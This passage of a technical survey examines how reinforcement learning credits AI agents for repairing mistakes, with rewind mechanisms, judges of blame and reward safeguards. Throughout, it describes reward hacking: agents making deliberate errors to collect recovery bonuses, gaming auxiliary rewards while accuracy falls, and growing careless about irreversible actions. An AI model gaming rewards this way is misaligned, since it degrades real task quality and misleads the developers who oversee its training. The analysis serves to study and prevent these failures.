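This guarantee assumes that the judge has identified the right causes. It also applies only to the corrections within one batch of attempts, not to what the agent learns from them. Diao and colleagues give a counterexample in which a single weight in the model controls both the error and the repair, and each happens half the time. If the weight affects the repair more than $2/\eta$ times as strongly as it affects the error, an update that makes the repair more likely also makes the error more likely. When $\eta$ is 0.5, this threshold is four times.

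ECHO applies each correction only to the tokens of its own action, so the credit for going back never reaches the wrong click. SCoRe separates the credit for its two answers in the same way. The error in the example would get its −0.20 even without a budget. The budget mainly limits how much the credit for the repair can encourage errors indirectly, through shared weights. If the repair earned the full 0.30, the weight would need to affect the repair only 1.33 times as strongly as the error for errors to increase. The increase may be modest, though. If the weight affected the repair five times as strongly, with the budget in place, the error rate would rise from 50% to about 56% and then stop, because the push from the repair weakens as the repair becomes more reliable.

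### What the experiments show

Diao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on 92 customer-service tasks from the retail and airline parts of τ²-Bench, then tested them on six tool-use benchmarks. At both sizes, ECHO scored highest on five of the six and trailed by less than a point on the other. Its largest lead was on ToolSandbox, which the models hadn't trained on. With ECHO, the 4B model scored 76.4% there, compared with 68.2% for the next best, and the 8B model scored 74.4%, compared with 68.9%.

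The competing models differ from ECHO in more than their rewards, so comparing different rewards on the same 8B model is more informative. BFCL-v3 tests function calls over several turns.

| Training of the 8B model | τ²-Bench | BFCL-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 28.9% |
| Outcome reward only | 31.1% | 40.4% |
| Outcome reward and a penalty for the first error | 37.8% | – |
| Outcome reward and a penalty for every error | – | 44.8% |
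| ECHO | 40.6% | 49.2% |

The table includes the best simple penalty on each benchmark. On τ²-Bench, ECHO gained 9.5 points over the outcome reward, and penalizing only the first error gained 6.7. On BFCL-v3, ECHO gained 8.8 points, and penalizing every error gained about half that. These simple penalties give no credit for repairs, so an agent has no incentive to make mistakes. None of the published variants removes only the credit for repairs, so the contribution of that credit is unknown.

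Diao and colleagues also removed four parts of ECHO one at a time: the assessment from the agent's viewpoint, the sharing of consequences, the repair budget, and a filter on the judge's findings. Each removal lowered the scores on both benchmarks. Removing the assessment from the agent's viewpoint lowered them the most, and removing the repair budget lowered them the least.

This could mean that agents rarely learn to make mistakes for the sake of repairing them, but the test is weak. It measured task success, which deliberate errors don't necessarily lower, as the word tagger with an undo action showed. Training was also short, at 75 updates and about 7,200 attempts. Most importantly, the version without a budget still penalized every error separately from its repair, so agents had little incentive to make errors. The result suggests that a budget adds little to a method that already penalizes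 errors this way. It is much weaker evidence of how often agents would exploit a plain recovery bonus.

### Can the judge assign blame correctly?

All of these calculations depend on the judge. If it misclassified the agent's own error as an outside failure, the error would carry no penalty and the repair would earn full credit.

Diao and colleagues measured the accuracy of five possible judges on 100 hand-checked samples and trained an agent with each. The judges' skill at using tools was a poor guide to how well they judged. Kimi-K2.6 Thinking produced the best agent, 1.24 points ahead of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, although Qwen scored higher on a tool-use benchmark. The accuracy figures are rough because, with 100 samples, a judge that was right 80% of the time would have a margin of error of about eight points either way. The evidence for similar schemes is also thin. *TRIAGE* (2026), which has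 a language model sort agents' steps by role, reports one disagreement with hand labels, but across only 12 search attempts. The paper calls for a larger check of whether the judge recognizes useful progress in failed attempts.

ECHO filters the judge's findings. It sorts them into six groups, according to whether they report a new error, a missed correction or a successful correction, and whether the evidence is explicit or needs interpretation. Two people check a sample from each group. ECHO uses a group only if the sample contains at least 50 events and shows with high confidence that fewer than 10% of the findings are wrong. This rule excludes any group with at least one mistake in a sample of 50, or at least four in a sample of 100.

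The filter makes frequent misjudgments less likely, but some accepted findings will still be wrong. It also relies on new attempts resembling the ones people checked. Training changes the agent and tends to reinforce whatever the judge wrongly credits, so Diao and colleagues recommend checking new attempts as training goes on.

Most of the judge's possible mistakes wouldn't make an error profitable. If it recognizes a repair as the agent's own but the penalty for the original error fails the filter, the budget for that repair is zero. The dangerous mistake is to accept a false outside cause, and requiring environment records makes that harder. This requirement might not stop an agent that sends requests so fast that a server refuses them and then earns credit for waiting, because the server's records would show a genuine refusal.

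High accuracy on a benchmark wouldn't settle the matter either. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examines Who&When Pro, a benchmark in which models must find the step that caused a failure. For one agent system, a rule that picks the last step containing any reasoning, whatever the text says, finds the labelled step in 310 of 311 attempts. This works because the benchmark's creators planted each error through an added instruction and then resumed the run, and in that system the resumed steps contain no reasoning.

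*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) proposes replacing the judge with an experiment that changes one step, runs the agent onward several times and measures how much the outcome shifts. Unlike a single record, this could show whether a failure needed one error or both. Shah cites an accuracy of about 14% for the best judges on the original Who&When benchmark, though newer models may do better. The replay method correctly split the blame between two interacting steps in an artificial test with known causes. However, it requires many extra runs and an environment that allows them.

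### Safeguards that need no judge of blame

Simpler rules can also limit what an agent gains from its mistakes. The table applies some of them to an agent in the web shop that always notices a wrong order, goes back and completes the task. The basic bonus for going back is 0.10. For comparison, the last row adds ECHO's corrections to the outcome reward. There, a single wrong order carries a penalty of 0.20, and the repair returns half of it.

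| Rule | No detour | One detour | 13 detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus every time | 1.00 | 1.10 | 2.30 |
| Bonus only if the task succeeds | 1.00 | 1.10 | 2.30 |
| Bonus reduced to 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.13 |
| One bonus per wrong order | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.10 to 2.30 |
| Bonus every time, minus 0.06 per action | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| ECHO | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

ECHO's penalties don't grow in proportion to the number of errors, because it limits their total to 0.5 per attempt.

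Paying extra rewards only when the final answer is right, known as correctness gating, solves a different problem. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a search agent whose reward combined the accuracy of its answer with separate terms for grounding the answer in its sources, avoiding repeated searches and similar habits. The training score reached about 0.50 while exact matches on held-out questions fell from an average of 26.8% to 19.9%. The agent was collecting the extra rewards without getting the answers right. Verma then multiplied the extra terms by

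$$f\,\sigma(f)$$

where $f$ measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The multiplier is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for an overlap of one half and 0.73 for a perfect answer. This removed the reward for good habits in wrong attempts, and an ungated version did worse.

Other results also suggest that a gate helps. In *OpenReward* (2025), which trains models to use tools when judging long answers, removing the gate led to excessive searching. In *H²R* (2026), a mathematics model scored 45.7% with a strict gate and 39.1% with none, but these percentages are consistent with a set of 46 problems, so the difference may be only three problems.

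A gate doesn't discourage an error that the agent always repairs, because the final answer is right and the agent still gets the bonus. With Verma's multiplier, the detour in the shop would earn an extra 0.073 instead of 0.10. Gating does help when the agent misses some of its mistakes. If the agent notices half of them, gating raises the one-time bonus needed to make the wrong click worthwhile from 0.80 to 1.14. If it notices 90%, the threshold rises from 0.10 to 0.13. If it notices all of them, the threshold is zero with or without the gate.

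Gating also has drawbacks. Verma warns that it fails when right answers are rare, because the agent then almost never receives the extra rewards. *FaithEyes* (2026), which trains models to examine images with tools, reports that tool use fell almost to zero when the reward for helpful calls depended on a correct answer. Rewarding helpful calls independently of the answer prevented this. If an attempt fails for another reason, gating also withholds credit for a sound repair, and the outcome reward still penalizes that repair.

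Keeping the repair bonus small helps keep right answers ranked above wrong ones. In *A-RSI* (2026), a self-training method for models that process images, small rewards for formatting and for finishing properly never lifted a wrong answer above a right one in 1,000 tests, though they could still raise the reward for an answer that stayed wrong. Among equally successful attempts, even a small repair bonus still favours one that made an error and fixed it over one that made no error.

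GRPO makes this worse because it divides by the standard deviation of rewards within a group of attempts. Suppose four attempts all complete the task, and one earns an extra 0.01 for a repaired detour. That attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58, exactly as they would with a bonus of 0.10. Keeping the bonus small therefore does little to discourage deliberate errors once the agent reliably succeeds, which is also when an error puts little of the task reward at risk. Combining a small bonus with a gate doesn't remove the problem. *LexiHorizon* (2026) multiplies a bonus for search effort by the quality of the answer and stops increasing it after 30 tool calls. An agent that answers correctly can still earn more by making unnecessary calls up to that limit.

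Crediting repairs only once per error stops an agent from earning credit repeatedly by opening the same wrong order and going back. But it can still earn credit by opening 13 different wrong orders, and the developer needs a way to tell whether two errors are the same. Crediting only one repair per attempt is stricter and easier to check, but the agent still earns credit for its first detour and gets none for a second genuine repair.

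A developer could instead reward the agent for judging its own results correctly. *ReSeek* (2025) trains search agents to judge whether their latest result was useful, and compares each judgment with a relevance score based on the correct answer. A correct judgment earns the same reward whether the result was good or bad, so a bad search earns no more than a good one if the agent judges both equally well. If bad results are easier to recognize, the agent may still earn more by producing them. It could also make extra searches just to judge them, unless the number of searches is limited.

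A penalty for each action can also outweigh the bonus. In the shop, a bonus of 0.10 requires a penalty above 0.05 per action, which adds up quickly on long tasks. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) reduces this problem by setting the number of allowed calls according to the task's complexity. Removing its penalty lowered the average score on three benchmarks by about nine points, although this doesn't show whether the agents were making deliberate errors. *WebSeer* (2025) penalizes only submitted answers, multiplying the reward by a factor of at most 1 for each submission. With a factor of 0.9, a right answer would earn 0.90 on the first try and 0.81 on the second.

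*Bench2Robust* (2026) trains agents to recover from tool failures without any bonus for repairs. A completed task earns 1, minus 0.02 for every step beyond the twelfth, with a minimum of 0.3. A separate penalty for repetition can take the reward below that minimum, and four or more identical calls reduce it to zero. An error can't raise the agent's reward, but a detour doesn't lower it if the task still finishes within 12 steps, so such errors can persist.

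## What changes when an agent can restore an earlier state?

The agents discussed so far could repair their mistakes only with the actions the task provides. Some developers also give agents a rewind, a mechanism outside the task that restores a saved copy of the environment, but neither method can reverse everything.

| Mistake | Undo action within the task | Rewind |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the wrong order | Go back to the list | Restores the list |
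| Saving an address on the wrong order | Type the old address again, if the agent kept a copy | Restores the old address, if the saved copy includes the shop's database |
| Overwriting a file | Write the file again, if the agent knows what it contained | Restores the exact file |
| Sending an email | None | None |

A rewind helps most when the agent can't reconstruct what it destroyed. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, describe a task in which an agent had to repair a software library for astronomical images and catalogue a set of files. Six of the files were deliberately malformed and had to stay unchanged. The agent ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting and overwrote them. Without a rewind, it wrote new malformed files, but their contents didn't match the originals, so it failed the task. With a rewind, it restored the six files, kept its finished repairs to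 the library, and completed the task.

AgentRewind records the agent's working directory after every model or tool call. It can't undo network requests or calls to outside services, so rewinding can make some mistakes worse. If the agent sends an email and then rewinds, the email stays sent but the record of sending it disappears from the agent's history, so the agent may send it again unless it left itself a note. Systems that can't save snapshots restart the task and replay the recorded actions up to the chosen point, which would resend any email sent before that point.

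### Comparing actions from the same state

Repeated visits to a state also help with credit assignment. If several attempts reach the wrong order's page, a developer can compare what the agent did next in each one and give going back credit for working better than continuing. The developer can assign credit for the wrong click separately, by comparing it with opening the right order from the list.

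Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, build this comparison into GRPO. Their method, GiGPO, looks for identical states within a group of attempts at the same task and gives each action taken there a second advantage:

$$A^S_t = \frac{R_t - \text{mean}(R)}{F}$$

Here $R_t$ is the discounted reward from that action onward, the mean is taken over all visits to the same state, and $F$ is either the standard deviation of $R_t$ over those same visits or 1. GiGPO adds this value to the usual advantage for the whole attempt.

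Their own example resembles the web shop. In one attempt, an agent picks the wrong item in an online store, goes back, picks the right one and succeeds. In another, it goes to the next page of results and fails. Both choices in the first attempt led to the same success, so only discounting ranks the right item above the wrong one. With a discount of 0.95 and $F$ set to 1, the same three choices in the web shop would get +0.35 for the right order, +0.25 for the wrong order and −0.60 for the choice that failed. The wrong order gets positive credit in this small group, but it would not over many attempts, because it leads to success only half as often as the right one.

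GiGPO is more useful once the agent always repairs the error. Suppose eight attempts all succeed and one of them includes the detour. GRPO gives every action an advantage of zero. GiGPO finds nine visits to the list and, after dividing by the standard deviation, gives each right click an advantage of +0.35 and the wrong click −2.83. These values are the same for any discount below 1. GiGPO therefore restores the penalty that disappears when repairing an error doesn't reduce the reward. However, it would penalize the wrong click just as heavily if opening that order had been a sensible guess.

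GiGPO needs at least two visits to a state to make a comparison. In the web shop, with one wrong order on the list, a group of eight attempts would visit that order's page at least twice only 58% of the time. With several wrong orders, the group would visit each one's page less often. If the group visits a page only once, going back from it gets only the credit given to the whole attempt, as under GRPO.

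Feng and colleagues report that GiGPO improves on GRPO by more than 12% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks, and by more than 9% on WebShop, a simulated store, with almost no extra computing time. The size of the gain seems to depend on the model and the task. A different team later compared the two methods using the newer Qwen3-4B. GiGPO and GRPO were about equal on ALFWorld (90.9% and 91.3%), but GiGPO led by 3 to 9 points on three other benchmarks.

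### Training with a rewind

That comparison comes from Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Travel Back to Move Forward*. Their method, ReTRAIL, uses rewinds to create repeated visits on purpose. An attempt works as follows:

1. The agent acts until it asks to return to an earlier checkpoint or makes a fatal mistake.
2. It writes a short reflection on what it learned from the branch it is about to abandon.
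3. The system restores the environment and the agent's history to the checkpoint, then adds the reflection.
4. The agent continues from there. It can ask for up to three rewinds, and a rewind doesn't refund any of its 60 model calls.

For training, ReTRAIL splits each attempt into segments that end at a rewind, a failure, a success or the call limit. State-Anchored GRPO then gives each action the advantage

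$$A = \text{Norm}(S) + 0.5\,\text{Norm}(G)$$

where Norm subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation. $S$ is the progress at the end of the action's segment, compared with other segments of the same task. $G$ is the reward from the action until the segment ends, compared with other actions taken from the same state after the same retained history.

Credit from later steps doesn't pass back through the rewind. If an agent opens the wrong order, rewinds and then succeeds, the success counts towards neither the wrong click nor the decision to rewind. If the shop gave only an outcome reward, rewinding from the wrong order would earn 0 while carrying on would earn 0.10 on average, so the second term would favour carrying on. Rewinding does better in this comparison when carrying on would lead to penalties. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of when and how far to rewind gets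 no direct feedback from what follows, and suggest addressing this in future work.

ReTRAIL was tested on MineSweeper, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and the simulated science experiments in ScienceWorld. The table shows average success across the four.

| Training | No rewind | Agent may rewind | Agent may also retry after a fatal mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% | 64.7% | 72.3% |
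| GiGPO | 71.0% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| ReTRAIL | 71.2% | 76.8% | 89.7% |

Agents that had not trained with a rewind gained nothing from having one. ReTRAIL's agent, which had trained with one, gained 5.6 points, and more on long tasks than on short ones. With up to three attempts (last column), the largest gain was on MineSweeper, where success rose from 58.8% without a rewind to 95.3%. An agent that hits a mine and then returns to an earlier board knows where that mine is, and each board has only three. Knowing a mine's location doesn't explain the whole gain, since the best competing method reached only 70.8% with the same number of attempts.

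Ye and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed or replaced. When the agent couldn't choose to rewind, its success rate within a single attempt fell from 87.5% to 72.3% on Sokoban and from 63.5% to 58.1% on MineSweeper. When it kept the raw record of the abandoned branch instead of a reflection, its success rate over three attempts on MineSweeper fell from 95.3% to 69.7%. Replacing State-Anchored GRPO with GiGPO lowered that rate from 95.3% to 90.1%.

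### Can a poor attempt raise the reward?

ReTRAIL trains the reflections with a separate reward, the progress of the new branch minus the progress of the abandoned one:

$$r = V_{\text{new}} - V_{\text{abandoned}}$$

In ALFWorld, $V$ is the largest share of the goal's conditions that the agent met at any point in the branch. If the new branch meets all of them, the reward is 0.5 when the abandoned branch met half and 1 when it met none, so a poor first attempt raises the reward.

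The agent has little to gain from failing first, however, because the reward applies only to the tokens of the reflection. By the time the agent writes the reflection, it can no longer change the actions in the abandoned branch. Those actions get their credit from their own segment, and a poor attempt lowers that credit. If a developer instead applied the difference in progress to the whole trajectory, failing first would raise the agent's reward, as it did for the chart model that spoiled its first drafts.

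One remaining weakness is that the same weights produce the actions and the reflections, so training one can change the other. Another is that the reward compares reflections written after different branches of the same task, so a vague reflection after a terrible branch can score higher than a helpful one after a decent branch. This makes the training signal noisier.

The agent showed no sign of having learned to start badly. Without a rewind, it did as well as GiGPO on average. This test would miss an agent that starts badly only when it knows it can rewind, but under ReTRAIL's rules such an agent would gain nothing from a worse first branch. The subtraction itself seems useful, because success over three attempts dropped by 15.1 points on MineSweeper and 8.8 points on Sokoban when Ye and colleagues rewarded only the new branch's progress.

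### What the agent keeps after a rewind

If rewinding also erased the agent's memory, the agent would probably repeat its mistake. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studies what the agent should remember. The method needs no training. A reviewer that uses the same model as the agent decides whether to rewind. It does this either when the agent asks or at intervals that shorten when the attempt looks risky. It then looks for the latest checkpoint that avoids the problem, to preserve as much good work as possible.

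The agent keeps a written memory with four parts: the goal, facts about the environment, what earlier attempts achieved, and why the last one failed. The memory leaves out the agent's current situation, because a note such as "the drawer is open" may be false after the rewind. Each cause of failure must also be recorded with the conditions in which it applied. Without them, a note that heating doesn't work could stop the agent from ever trying it again, even if heating failed only because the stove was off.

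With three different models, combining rewinds with written lessons raised average success on three benchmarks by 4.6 to 7.8 points over a plain agent. Yu and colleagues also tested the two parts separately on ScienceWorld, using DeepSeek-V3. The plain agent succeeded 67.9% of the time, compared with 69.4% with rewinds alone, 70.5% with lessons alone, and 76.8% with both. These percentages fit a set of 271 tasks, which would mean the full method solved 17 more tasks than lessons alone.

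The full method averaged 0.92 rewinds and almost ten extra model calls per task, on top of about 42 steps. Methods that rewound more did not succeed more often. A version that reviewed at fixed intervals rewound more than the full method but succeeded only 69.0% of the time. An older method that rewound about three times per task succeeded 53.5% of the time, which was worse than the plain agent.

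Zhuang and colleagues found larger gains when they tested AgentRewind with GPT-5.4 on 82 long engineering tasks, each with a hidden list of requirements. After a failed submission, the agent was told the first requirement it had missed. It could then choose an earlier checkpoint to restore and leave itself a note.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewind | 62.2% |
| Restart from the beginning, with notes | 78.0% |
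| AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| AgentRewind, files not restored | 43.9% |
| AgentRewind, agent's history not restored | 65.9% |
| AgentRewind, no note | 51.2% |

A partial rewind can be worse than none. If the system restores the agent's history but not its files, the agent acts on an outdated description of those files. It may also repeat the mistake that led to the rewind, unless the system leaves it a note about what went wrong.

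Zhuang and colleagues also continued 50 failed runs, each from where it had stopped. The agent completed 15 of them with a rewind and 4 without. This is good evidence that a rewind helps stuck agents, because both versions started from identical states.

The gains may be smaller in ordinary use. The team built the 82 tasks around operations that the usual tools can't undo, and on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 the rewind raised success only from 78.7% to 83.1%, a gain of four tasks out of 89. The runs also had no limit on steps or tokens and stopped only after five submissions in a row had failed on the same requirement, so the versions were not compared at equal numbers of steps or tokens.

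### How agents recover without a rewind

Agents that cannot restore an earlier state still repair many of their errors. Duan and colleagues studied recovery in 1,259 runs of desktop and web tasks. Two language models independently marked the errors, and three researchers checked every annotation. The agents repaired 725 of the 1,403 errors identified. In 172 of those repairs, nearly a quarter, the agent never showed that it had recognised the error, so a reward for noticing mistakes would miss these cases.

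Repairing only some of the errors was no better than repairing none:

| Errors repaired in the run | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| All | 60.0% |
| Some | 18.0% |
| None | 20.6% |

A likely reason is that a single remaining error is enough to make a task fail. The partly repaired group also probably contains harder tasks, because a run can count as partly repaired only if it had at least two errors. Even so, the figures are a reason to be cautious about rewarding each repair separately, since a recovery bonus would reward many repairs in runs that still failed.

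The study also suggests waiting before forcing a rewind. Most repairs came within a few steps, although the slowest took 78. A system that rewound as soon as an error appeared would often interrupt an agent that was about to fix it. Duan and colleagues trained a predictor to judge, at the moment of an error, whether the agent would repair it. Depending on the agent, the predictor caught 59% to 75% of the errors that went unrepaired, and about 70% of its warnings were correct.

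Coding agents allow a finer measure of lost progress. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Model Behavior through Agent Trajectories*, compare the agent's code after each edit with fixes known to be correct. The distance $D$ is the share of the nearest fix that is still missing. They split it into two parts:

$$D(t) = M(t) + B(t)$$

$M$ is the smallest distance the agent has reached so far, and $B$ is how far the current distance has risen above $M$. Suppose a fix has ten lines. An agent that has written six of them is at a distance of 0.4. If it then deletes three, the distance rises to 0.7, so $M$ stays at 0.4 and $B$ becomes 0.3. A step reward equal to each decrease in $M$ would be positive only when the agent reaches a smaller distance than ever before.

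Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had the same success rate on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 bug reports, but average lost ground peaked at 0.047 for Gemini and 0.014 for Opus. Gemini didn't necessarily make more mistakes, because an agent can also lose ground deliberately. In one run, Gemini removed a change on purpose, found a second bug as a result, and then solved the task.

A developer could track lost ground during training to look for deliberate errors, which did not show up in the final accuracy of the word tagger or the chart model. It would be suspicious if lost ground rose while the success rate stayed steady. But the measure only counts missing parts of the fix, so an agent that wrote all the right lines, added a bug and then removed it would show no lost ground.

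### Carelessness where actions are final

An agent that trains with only a small penalty for rewinding may learn to rely on it. Suppose the agent in the web shop can check the order number before it saves an address. Checking lowers the reward by 0.01, and without the check the agent saves to the wrong order one time in ten. If the agent always notices the mistake, and rewinding and trying again lowers the reward by 0.03, skipping the check loses only 0.003 on average, so training would favour skipping it. If the save is final and a mistake loses the whole reward of 1, skipping the check loses 0.10 on average, so an agent that has learned to skip it would do better to check.

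No published study seems to test this directly. The closest evidence is ReTRAIL's performance without a rewind, especially on Sokoban, where pushing a box into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. ReTRAIL's agent solved 76.6% of the puzzles without a rewind, compared with 70.3% for GRPO and 78.9% for GiGPO. The test set has 128 puzzles, so the gap to GiGPO could easily be chance. Training with rewinds evidently did not make the agent much more reckless in this game.

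This result may come from ReTRAIL's unusual way of assigning credit. An action that leads to a rewind keeps the poor score of its abandoned segment, even if the agent succeeds later. With an ordinary outcome reward, the later success would make up for the mistake, and the agent would have less reason to be careful. In a game, a fatal mistake shows up as a loss, but a browser agent could email the wrong person and still complete its task, so the mistake would not lower its success rate.

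Training environments can make this problem worse. A developer usually simulates the email system so that the agent doesn't write to real people. If the saved copy includes the simulated outbox, a rewind also removes the sent email, so the agent trains in a world where emails can be unsent. Ye and colleagues caution that restoring a state in their benchmarks doesn't mean real consequences can be reversed, and they recommend safeguards and human oversight for actions with real consequences.

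A direct test would train two copies of an agent with the same reward, one with rewinds and one without, and then count how often each takes an irreversible action without checking first. In the meantime, a developer could switch rewinds off in some training attempts and tell the agent when they are off. They could also exclude the simulated outbox from the saved state, so that emails stay sent after a rewind and the agent still loses reward for sending the wrong ones.
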